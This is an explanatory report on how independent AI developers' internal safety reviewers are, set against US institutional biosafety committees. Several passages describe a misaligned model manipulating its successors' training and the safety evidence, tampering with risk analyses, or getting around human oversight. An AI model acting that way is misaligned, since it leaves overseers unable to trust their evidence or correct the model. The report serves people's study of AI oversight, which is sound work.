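# How independent are AI developers' internal safety reviewers? OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic measured against institutional biosafety committees

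## What internal safety reviewers are, and six questions that test their independence

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly judge for themselves whether a new model is safe. They give this job to a reviewing body, which is a committee, council or officer inside the company that examines the evidence and judges whether to continue training the model, let staff use it, or release it to customers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses a committee of its board, and Google DeepMind uses councils of managers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a designated officer who decides together with the chief executive. All three companies publish a safety framework, a set of rules for which precautions a model's capabilities require, and their reviewers apply it to the model under review.

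The weakness of this arrangement is that the company that employs or appoints the reviewers earns money when it releases a model and loses ground to competitors when it doesn't. Anthropic admits in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that work on reducing risk "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities." An independent reviewer is one who can object despite this pressure. Reviewers also need competence, which can conflict with independence because the employee who ran the tests probably understands a model better than any outsider. An outsider with no ties to the company still has to understand the evidence to protect anyone.

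### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains the model, in part by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The main precaution at this stage is to keep the model in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to anything outside it. Internal deployment begins when OpenAI's staff start using the model. At this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) and monitors what it does. External deployment gives access to customers, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

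A reviewing body can intervene well before a model is released. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally that documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as a goal it has not yet reached.

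An older rule, in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, ties the timing of precautions to the level of danger. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This second requirement now applies to Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) designated as the company's first Critical model, in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage.

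Internal deployment is the stage that outsiders see least. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. When a company releases a model, the public finds faults and the company often fixes them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals, even though it shapes what the company can release next. The paper contrasts this with medicine, where a drug company must send its trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, long before patients can buy the drug.

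This stage also matters because of a threat described in Anthropic's policy. A misaligned model used heavily inside an AI company could manipulate how the company trains the model's successors and the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. If that happened, a reviewer who first examined a successor just before its release would be relying on manipulated evidence.

Whether a reviewer's remit covers internal use can depend on how "deploy" is defined. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, found that the word could in most cases be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. It also warned that companies may increasingly withhold models from the public for competitive gain, which would leave a reviewer who covers only releases with less to review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which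 the company wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements, provides for approval of "continued development and internal use" as well as deployment. But its risk assessments cover internally deployed models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Review also does not have to come before the decision. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and does not time these reports to model releases. If the company starts using a powerful model internally between two Risk Reports, and no other report would cover that decision, it discusses in the next one how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The designated officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions at the time, but everyone who depends on the report learns the reasoning later.

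A reviewing body could in principle reopen a case after a model's release because of a later test result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, lists testing after deployment among the features that such policies share, along with testing before deployment and during training.

### Directors, managers and a single officer

The members of a board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, oversee the company's executives. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's committee as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. Directors are senior enough to refuse a chief executive, but they work part-time and get most of their information about a model from the people they oversee.

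An internal reviewer can be a council of managers, such as the Launch Review forum that approves model releases at Google DeepMind (Google, 2026). The managers are close to the work and can ask for another test the same afternoon. But they answer to the executives whose launch they are judging, and they will need their colleagues' cooperation on the next project.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is one employee who carries out the company's policy and approves decisions under it. Having a single officer makes it clear who is responsible, but anyone who wants to influence a decision also knows whom to pressure, and the officer has no fellow panel members to share that pressure.

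Few companies fit a single form. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which works below the board committee. Google has an AGI Futures Council, which includes Google's senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Anyone asking whether "the company's reviewer" is independent first has to specify which one.

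### Stopping, advising and being told

A committee's name is a poor guide to its powers. In May 2024, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee, which included its chief executive, Sam Altman, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). This role was advisory, meaning the board could ignore the recommendations. That September, OpenAI kept the committee's name but reconstituted it under Kolter, without Altman, and announced that it would have authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. That authority is blocking power, the right to stop or delay an action.

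Notification is weaker than advice, because the body hears about a decision that others have already made. Under Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports, the same body may be notified of one report and have to approve another. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans that follow from it, then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a body of trustees, separate from Anthropic's investors, that can elect some of the company's directors. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other developers' models already create, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

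Blocking power also depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If a launch needs the reviewer's approval, inaction stops it. If the reviewer can only delay a launch, the launch goes ahead unless the reviewer notices a problem, decides that it is serious and acts in time. Requiring approval is much safer when the reviewer is a busy part-time committee.

All of this concerns formal independence, which charters and contracts set out in their rules on appointment, removal, financial interests and powers. Independence in practice depends on whether the body gets the facts, objects when it should, and prevails when it objects. A committee may have an absolute veto but never hear of a test that should have worried it, while an adviser with no formal power may get its way every time because the chief executive trusts it or fears its resignation.

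Formal independence is fairly easy to check because most of the documents are public, but independence in practice is much harder. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, uses the restructuring agreements to list the safety committee's formal powers, which include halting model releases. For evidence that the committee has used its powers, the group relies on Kolter's testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had delayed releases, which came out only because of the lawsuit. A committee that has never blocked a release is also hard to judge from outside, because it may have seen only safe models, persuaded the company to fix problems early, or approved everything without proper scrutiny.

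### The six questions

1. Who appoints, pays and can remove the members? A reviewer whose job depends on the person who wants the launch has a reason to find the evidence reassuring. Directors do better than staff here, so long as somebody other than management chooses the directors. At OpenAI, Not For Private Gain reports, the nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the commercial company, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests). Anthropic's governance rules list six duties for its officer but do not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer.

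2. What financial or personal stake do they have, and are any of them outsiders? Someone who holds shares in the company loses money if a delay hurts it, however honest they are. Anthropic has written a usable standard for this, though only for the external reviewers it brings in to comment on its Risk Reports. Those reviewers, and anyone above them in their own organization's reporting chain, may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. An employee with shares would fail that test. Outsiders matter for a second reason, which is that they don't have to go on working beside the people they have just refused.

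3. What can they stop, and at which stage? A veto over release does nothing about a model that staff have already used for months, or that a thief could copy from the company's servers. A body with power over training and internal use can act while the danger is still inside the building. It also has to act on thinner evidence, because a half-trained model has not yet shown everything it will be able to do.

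4. What are they shown, by whom, and with what staff of their own? Reviewers can't object to a result they never see. OpenAI's 2024 announcement had "company leadership" brief the committee on safety evaluations, which puts the people under review in charge of the evidence. A body with its own analysts, or a direct line to the staff who run the tests, has a way around that. The line works only if staff feel safe using it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group shortly after OpenAI dismissed all three of them from its safety staff. They argued that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak, and that those who work on safety "see risks before anyone else." Theirs is one side of a dispute, but the dependence they describe holds whoever is right about the dismissals. Anthropic raises a newer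 difficulty: AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, in which case reviewers would have to ask whether a model had tampered with it.

5. Who can overrule them or rewrite their rules? OpenAI's leadership may reject what the Safety Advisory Group recommends. Rewriting is less visible than overruling and can matter more, since a reviewer who faithfully applies a weakened rule has nothing to object to. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The rewrite of February 2026 separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard unilaterally. Four more versions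 followed by July. Some revisions strengthen oversight: in April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the right to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Under the current policy the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. So the officer who applies the rules also helps to draft them.

6. What does the public learn, and who outside can enforce the rules? If nobody outside can tell whether the company followed its own procedure, the procedure binds the company only as long as the company wants it to. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results," his own new employer's board included: Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*,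 was careful to add that his joining was no endorsement of OpenAI's practices. Companies differ in how much they give outsiders to verify. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the new governance section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) thin, and judged that the framework still rests on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Publication is only half of the question, because a reader who spots a broken promise may have no power to do anything about it.

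The answers interact, and the worst one usually matters more than the average, so adding them up into a score would be misleading. A body with full blocking power but no information is weak, and so is a well-informed one that the chief executive can dissolve.

### Why biosafety committees are a fair comparison

An institutional biosafety committee is a closer match for these bodies than a drug regulator, which is an outside authority, and no developer claims that its own committee is one. Biosafety committees at US research institutions review work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, meaning genetic material that scientists have recombined or made in the laboratory. Like the AI companies' reviewers, a biosafety committee sits inside the organization whose work it judges and reviews that work case by case. Its institution also gains when the work goes ahead, through grants and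 publications if not sales, while an accident could harm people who had no say in the decision. The main difference in design is that federal guidelines prescribe much of how the committee works, including a place for members from outside the institution, whereas AI developers have largely designed their own review bodies.

The comparison favours biosafety committees in one respect. They review a plan that names the organism, the genes and the laboratory precautions, and they can usually assess the danger before the work begins. Reviewers at an AI developer often can't know what a model will be able to do until the company has already trained it.

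## Institutional biosafety committees: membership, powers and record

Biosafety committees grew out of scientists' worries about genetic engineering. In 1974 a panel led by Paul Berg, one of the Stanford researchers who had found a way to insert foreign DNA into bacteria, warned that some of the new molecules could be hazardous. A conference at Asilomar, California, discussed precautions the next year, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) recounts that Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission to regulate genetic engineering instead, and that major scientific organizations rallied to defeat his bill. Since then, research institutions have mostly reviewed their own work under rules that NIH writes.

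### Who sits on a committee, and who puts them there

NIH (2024) sets out the current rules in its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. A committee needs at least five members who together can assess the safety of the research and identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. NIH suggests local health officials or people who work nearby in medicine or environmental protection. A committee that must approve certain plant or animal work also needs an expert in containing plants or animals. NIH recommends, but doesn't require, a member from the laboratory technical staff.

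An institution doing riskier research must appoint a biological safety officer, who must be a member of the committee. This applies if the institution works at either of the two strictest of the four biosafety levels, grows more than 10 litres of culture at a time, or uses gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. The officer inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and reports violations to the committee, so members don't have to rely only on what the applicant tells them. But *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper, says biosafety professionals often lack "the authority or structure needed to act decisively."

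The institution chooses the members. At UNT Health, a Texas university, the vice president for research appoints them for three years and can reappoint them repeatedly. At Virginia Tech, the appointment letter comes from the senior vice president for research and innovation. Both officials are also responsible for their university's research, so they have reasons to want it to go ahead. The institution also employs most of the members, since only two need to come from outside. NIH's Office of Science Policy provides some check by approving each committee's membership and receiving a yearly roster with biographical sketches. Its staff can count the outside members, but they can't tell from a biographical sketch who would be willing to reject a project.

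Members are often volunteers who serve on top of their ordinary jobs. NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) notes that at many institutions the work counts toward the service that faculty need for promotion and tenure. But members seeking promotion or tenure can find it awkward to object. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, was seeking tenure when he became chair of Virginia Tech's committee. He needed the approval of senior colleagues, but as chair he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough. He told Undark that these conversations could become confrontational.

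Members may not review a project that they work on, expect to work on, or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions. This rule does not exclude members whose department would benefit from the grant.

### One experiment, from registration to accident

Suppose a virologist at an NIH-funded university wants to insert the gene for a fluorescent protein into dengue virus, so that infected cells glow under a microscope. She may not start until the biosafety committee has approved the work. NIH defines the start as the moment she introduces the recombinant molecules into an organism, cell or virus.

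She first files a signed registration document. It lists the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequence, the host, the vector (which carries the gene into the host), any protein she will try to produce, and the containment she proposes. She bases that proposal on her own initial risk assessment, which NIH concedes is "ultimately a subjective process."

The assessment begins with the virus's risk group. Group 1 agents don't cause disease in healthy adults, while Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment or vaccine. Dengue viruses belong to Group 2, whose agents cause disease that is rarely serious and can often be treated or prevented. Researchers usually handle modified Group 2 agents at Biosafety Level 2, the second of four containment levels. The group and the level often match, but a modification that makes a virus more dangerous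 than its parent is a reason for stricter containment, and a strain that has irreversibly lost what made it virulent may qualify for less strict containment.

The committee then makes its own assessment of the containment level and examines the virologist's laboratory, procedures and staff training. Adelman's committee at Virginia Tech received protocols of 50 to 100 pages each, which he assigned to members with relevant expertise. If nobody at the university knew the pathogen, he sent the protocol to someone at another institution. Suppose the members discuss the dengue protocol and vote to approve it, on condition that a new student completes training before handling the virus. The committee notifies the virologist, who can begin once the student has completed the training.

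Six months later she wants to infect mice. This changes the approved research, so she has to submit it for a second approval. NIH accepts Level 2 for growing dengue virus in culture but recommends stricter containment for inoculating animals, so the committee would probably raise the level. It has much less freedom to lower a level because, with a few exceptions, NIH must agree to any containment below what the Guidelines specify.

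An accident at Level 2 that causes an overt exposure, such as a technician jabbing a finger with a contaminated needle, must be reported immediately to NIH and to the committee, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. At Levels 3 and 4, even a potential exposure requires an immediate report. Other significant accidents, illnesses and violations must be reported within 30 days. The virologist, the committee and the university are each responsible for making sure that NIH is told, though one report is enough. This shared duty would make it hard for one person to conceal the accident, though the university as a whole might still be able to.

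Some experiments need more review than this one and many need less. The Guidelines sort them as follows.

| Type of work | Who reviews it, and when |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug-resistance trait that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could compromise control of a disease | The NIH director and the committee must both approve before the start, after at least 15 days of public comment |
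| Cloning genes for the most potent toxins | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee must both approve before the start |
| Transferring genes into human research participants | The committee and all other relevant authorities must approve before the start |
| Modifying agents in Risk Groups 2 to 4, most work with whole animals, cultures over 10 litres, gene drives | The committee must approve before the start |
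| Work that fits none of the other categories and is suitable for the lowest containment level, such as experiments with harmless bacteria | The investigator notifies the committee at the start, and the committee reviews the work afterwards |
| Exempt work, such as DNA that is not in any cell or virus and that nobody has altered to enter one | No registration |

If an experiment is so new that the Guidelines don't explicitly cover it, the committee may not authorize it until NIH has set the containment requirement.

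### Who can overrule the committee, and who enforces the rules

A university president who let an experiment go ahead after the committee refused it would put the university in breach of its funding conditions. NIH can suspend, limit or end its support for the project and for all other recombinant research at the institution. It can also require the institution to get NIH's approval in advance for every such project. These penalties also apply to experiments that NIH didn't pay for, because an institution that takes NIH money for recombinant research must follow the Guidelines in all its recombinant research. Anyone inside or outside the institution may report a violation.

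Only NIH, not the university, can amend the Guidelines. It must invite comments from the public and other agencies, then publish its decision with its responses. The university can add its own procedures, and it controls the committee's staff and appointments, so it still has plenty of informal influence.

These requirements depend on NIH funding, because the Guidelines aren't law and a company that takes no NIH money may be free to ignore them. NIH encourages such companies to comply voluntarily and relaxes the conflict-of-interest rule for those that do. Members of these companies' committees, except the unaffiliated ones, may vote on a project in which they have a direct financial interest, provided they don't work on it. Companies without NIH funding are still subject to legally binding regulations on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention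 (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture administer.

Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, go further than NIH by requiring anyone who does recombinant DNA research to maintain a biosafety committee, regardless of who funds the work. In Boston, research at Biosafety Levels 3 and 4 also needs approval from an independent committee convened by the city's public health commission. Kate Mellouk, who ran research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the local rules didn't necessarily make anyone safer and that the delays sometimes frustrated scientists. Leon Bethune of the health commission replied that its laboratory inspections gave an assurance "that federal oversight alone cannot provide."

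NIH also has a conflict of interest, because it funds the research it oversees. David Clem, a Cambridge city councillor, objected in 1976 that an agency "with a vested interest" in encouraging the research would also be enforcing the rules. More recently, David Gillum, a past president of the main US association of biosafety professionals, told Undark that many in the field would agree that NIH perhaps shouldn't police itself. Jessica Tucker, then a senior NIH official, saw no contradiction, because she considered oversight part of NIH's mission to fund research responsibly. She acknowledged that NIH didn't audit committees to see whether they worked, saying that auditing "isn't really our role as a funder." An older NIH compliance reminder had announced site visits for the coming year, but Tucker said NIH was dealing with compliance problems as they arose.

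### What the committees' record looks like

In 2004 Edward Hammond, co-founder of a bioweapons watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, asked 390 committees for the minutes of their meetings, which the Guidelines entitle any member of the public to obtain. Many universities declined, and others struggled to produce any record of a committee. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, a hub of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever having met.

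He then graded 218 college and university committees on their responses, according to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a repost of a Chronicle of Higher Education article. He concluded that institutions were badly prepared for a new task the committees were taking on, reviewing research that could be misused for terrorism or war. In a Sunshine Project survey of 439 committees at universities, institutes and companies, fewer than 5% offered "adequate" public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. For its 2006 survey, the Sunshine Project gave committees about six weeks to reply and warned that it would file a complaint with NIH against any that didn't (Sunshine Project, 2006).

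These numbers mostly measure how committees answered a campaigner's letter. A committee could review experiments carefully and still be slow or hostile when a stranger asked for its minutes. According to GMWatch, the committees and NIH's biotechnology office replied that many universities had misunderstood the guidelines, which were broadly written and open to several readings. In May 2004, the office sent committees a letter, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004), after a number of queries about how to prepare minutes and who could see them. Misunderstanding the guidelines may well explain why a committee refused to hand over its minutes, but it is a poor explanation for why a committee never met.

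Better evidence comes from surveys that a group of researchers ran in 2002, 2007 and 2010, each time asking hundreds of committees how they worked. Undark reports that many of those that answered broke NIH's rules by not training their members, and many by approving some research without the full committee. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to make sure that the relevant experiments reached the committee, which greatly weakens its power to veto them. Institutions reported these failings about themselves, so they probably didn't exaggerate them, and the committees that never replied may have been worse. CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the abstract of a talk at a Stanford security research centre, also describes "serious ongoing problems" based on four to five years of survey data, possibly from the same surveys. But the findings Undark reports are about procedure,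 and they don't show whether institutions with better committees had fewer accidents.

In 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from bacteria that the laboratory was studying. Regulations on dangerous pathogens required the university to tell the CDC, and unlike the NIH Guidelines, they had the force of law. The university still didn't report the infection until an outside group, the Sunshine Project, pursued its records in 2007. The CDC then suspended the university's work on such pathogens.

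NIH can be effective once it knows about a problem. Around 2007 it determined that Virginia Tech's committee wasn't functioning properly and made the members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman, who had just joined, recalled that investigators were used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping" and took some time to adapt. He came away convinced that a committee can work if it has a committed chair and strong support from the university, both of which the university can provide.

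Undark repeated Hammond's experiment on a small scale. In autumn 2021 its reporter asked eight institutions in the New York area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. None supplied minutes in the first six weeks. Four eventually sent them along with an invitation, and a fifth had its minutes ready to mail after nearly five months. The reporter observed three meetings, which were reassuring. Members at New York Medical College debated which of two containment levels a study needed, and at Columbia a community member questioned whether a laboratory planning to study both the SARS and MERS viruses could keep them from mixing. Outside members are there to ask such questions, but this one had expertise in clinical research, and Undark found that community members are often scientists or biosafety specialists themselves. Institutions are also likely to show journalists some of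 their better meetings.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thinks the design itself is at fault. The institution that will perform the research also evaluates it, which he considers a built-in conflict of interest, and he expects lax oversight from a system that nobody monitors or enforces. He wants binding law and an independent agency. He has also served for 20 years on the Rutgers committee, which he says functions well, so he doesn't claim that every internal committee must fail.

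Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, argues instead that a weak committee exposes an institution to too much trouble for complacency to make sense. In her experience, weak programmes are rare. Her argument is less convincing because, without audits, institutions often couldn't expect anyone to discover a weak committee. Rebecca Moritz, the biosafety director at Colorado State University and another defender of the committees, supported transparency so long as it didn't endanger intellectual property, security or researchers' personal safety. Virologists had recently received threats, so the concern about personal safety wasn't hypothetical.

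### Committees for hire

Companies and clinics that test gene therapies often need a biosafety committee but not a permanent one, so they hire a firm to run it. By 2022 three firms together ran more than 1,000 committees, according to Undark. One of them, Clinical Biosafety Services, started in 2017 with a single client and grew to more than 500 committees. Its clients paid about $6,000 a year, and the members it recruited earned about $150 a meeting. Its competitor Advarra used a core group of experts who each served on hundreds of committees, and added local people from a network of community members. It aimed to review a proposal within six business days.

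Unlike Adelman, a hired expert doesn't have to confront senior colleagues, but does face pressure from the client. Critics fear that a firm with a reputation for refusing proposals would lose business. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra answered that pay doesn't depend on the committee's decision, and that rubber-stamping would damage the reputation the firm relies on to win business. Fixed pay protects the individual reviewer but not the firm, which needs clients to renew their contracts. Comparing how often hired and in-house committees refuse or amend proposals would help to settle the argument.

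Gillum wondered whether these committees truly represent the institution and the community. He said companies had asked him to serve as a community member, although he is a prominent biosafety expert. He still believed that the committees met NIH's requirements.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

According to Howard University's *NIH NOT-OD-25-082 Guidance June 1, 2025*, from that date NIH publishes the rosters of all active committees registered with it and expects institutions to post the approved minutes of every meeting online, so Hammond would no longer need to send his letters. CITI Program, which provides research compliance training, adds in *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight With New IBC Requirements* that the rosters give every member's name and role. Institutions can redact private or proprietary details first, and they need to supply older minutes only on request.

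Posted minutes don't always let a reader judge whether a review was any good. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025), from a 48-minute meeting that June, record that the chair declared a conflict of interest as the investigator on the protocol under discussion. They don't record what anyone said about the protocol or whether the chair left the room. The Guidelines didn't cover this work, though, so the university may not have had to publish as much detail.

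A larger overhaul is under way. NIH (2025) launched its Biosafety Modernization Initiative in September 2025, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presented a draft policy to replace the Guidelines on 19 August 2026. Comments closed on 19 October. An NIH timeline (2026) scheduled the final policy for fall 2026. The draft would take effect six months after final publication, so the current Guidelines remain in force for now.

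The draft covers biohazards in general, including unmodified natural pathogens, though it drops genetically modified plants. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH funding. Approvals would expire after three years at most. The recusal rule would extend from direct financial interests to "any other conflict of interest." Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and post all their incident reports online, including those too minor to send to NIH. Under the current rules, people have to request incident reports through the Freedom of Information Act, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026).

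The draft is looser in one respect, because it would let one or a few members approve lower-risk research on the committee's behalf. The current rules forbid this, though many committees admitted to doing it in the surveys of 2002 to 2010. The full committee would be told of each approval and could find it in the minutes. This seems a reasonable trade if members spend the time they save on reviewing dangerous experiments. The draft does less about independence, since it keeps the minimum at two unaffiliated members and the institution would still set up the committee.

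The government no longer relies only on the local committee to review the most dangerous experiments. A policy of 20 July 2026, as summarized by the research-training provider CITI Program, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This is, roughly, work that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and that could have serious consequences for society. Research that might fall into this category can still get federal money, but only after two further reviews. The institution must first set up a review entity of at least five qualified members without conflicts of interest, and the policy encourages including local residents and members of the institution's biosafety committee. A single government-wide body of officials and experts then examines the project and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, which makes the final decision.

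This system also includes the audits that NIH never performed on biosafety committees. Investigators must state in writing whether their work meets the definition, and the government-wide body may check up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for more for up to five years. The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities. In early September NIH still listed all potential dangerous gain-of-function research as paused until it had worked out its own requirements. The funding ban doesn't apply to entirely private research, and according to the policy, stopping such work everywhere in the United States would take new legislation.

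## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI designed its own review bodies. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of company leaders, and the Safety and Security Committee is made up of board directors. Two state attorneys general later made OpenAI commit to some of the committee's rules.

### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI created the advisory group in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, according to AGORA's catalogue entry on that document, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman and three other directors led it. OpenAI also gave seats to five employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, so several members would be evaluating processes they ran. The committee had 90 days to report to the full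 board, which also included Altman.

Two more directors joined that summer. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, in June (OpenAI, 2024) and then added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

In September the board adopted the committee's recommendations, including a change to the committee itself. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter as chair and kept three other directors: Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman and the original chair, Bret Taylor, left, and the announcement listed no employees as members. The directors set out the new committee's powers in a unanimous written resolution dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI still hadn't published that resolution two years later, when Not For Private Gain (2026) asked for it.

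A corporate restructuring then turned some of these internal rules into commitments to government. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later controlled a commercial business. To make it easier for the business to raise money, OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal duties to protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose, intervened, and OpenAI then changed the plan. The business became a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls.

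Both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a six-page memorandum on 27 October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), a press release from the next day, lists many of the same terms. KPBS (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role."

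### Who appoints the reviewers

OpenAI promised both states that the committee would remain part of the nonprofit's board, so the company's executives can't dissolve it or replace its members. The nonprofit's directors presumably can, since they created it. But in early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. The California memorandum doesn't prevent the nonprofit's directors from removing a committee member who keeps refusing launches, and it doesn't cover how the nonprofit chooses its directors.

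The agreements require the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. Both states also required OpenAI to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI hadn't yet named one. OpenAI had added two directors in July, but it gave both seats on both boards.

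Paul Christiano's appointment later that month probably meets Delaware's requirement for at least two nonprofit directors, counting the chair, who don't serve on the company's board. The other is Kolter. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation announced him as a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

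California's wording is more awkward. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means as of October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the directors at that time should have left the company's board. The more natural reading seems to be anyone who is a director at the deadline, which includes him. Not For Private Gain apparently reads it this way too, since it urged OpenAI to name someone with relevant expertise and didn't insist on an existing director. The Foundation said the appointment built on its commitments to the attorneys general, but didn't say that Christiano fills this particular place.

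The Safety Advisory Group is much less independent of management. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, "OpenAI Leadership," meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, renewable by leadership. The chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate, makes any final decisions the group needs. So the chief executive chooses the people who may have to tell him that a model is unsafe, and he can drop any of them within a year by not reappointing them.

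### Members and their outside interests

The committee appears to have five members. OpenAI named four in September 2024, and O'Brien (2025) still counted four a year later in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*. Christiano would be the fifth. The table's information on commercial ties comes from Not For Private Gain, whose list of directors predates Christiano.

| Member | Background | On the company's board? | Known outside interests |
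|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | No, but may observe all meetings | No commercial ties listed |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora | Yes | Quora's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command | Yes | No commercial ties listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | No commercial ties listed |
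| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | No, non-voting observer | Adviser to a US government body that evaluates AI models |

On the available evidence, the committee has fewer conflicts of interest than the rest of the board. The campaign group Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and only one of them, D'Angelo, was on the committee. The other five include Taylor, whose company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the two directors added in July, who run banks that are OpenAI customers. The group's list is a poor substitute for financial disclosure. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and the California memorandum neither sets committee members' pay nor bars them from owning shares in the company.

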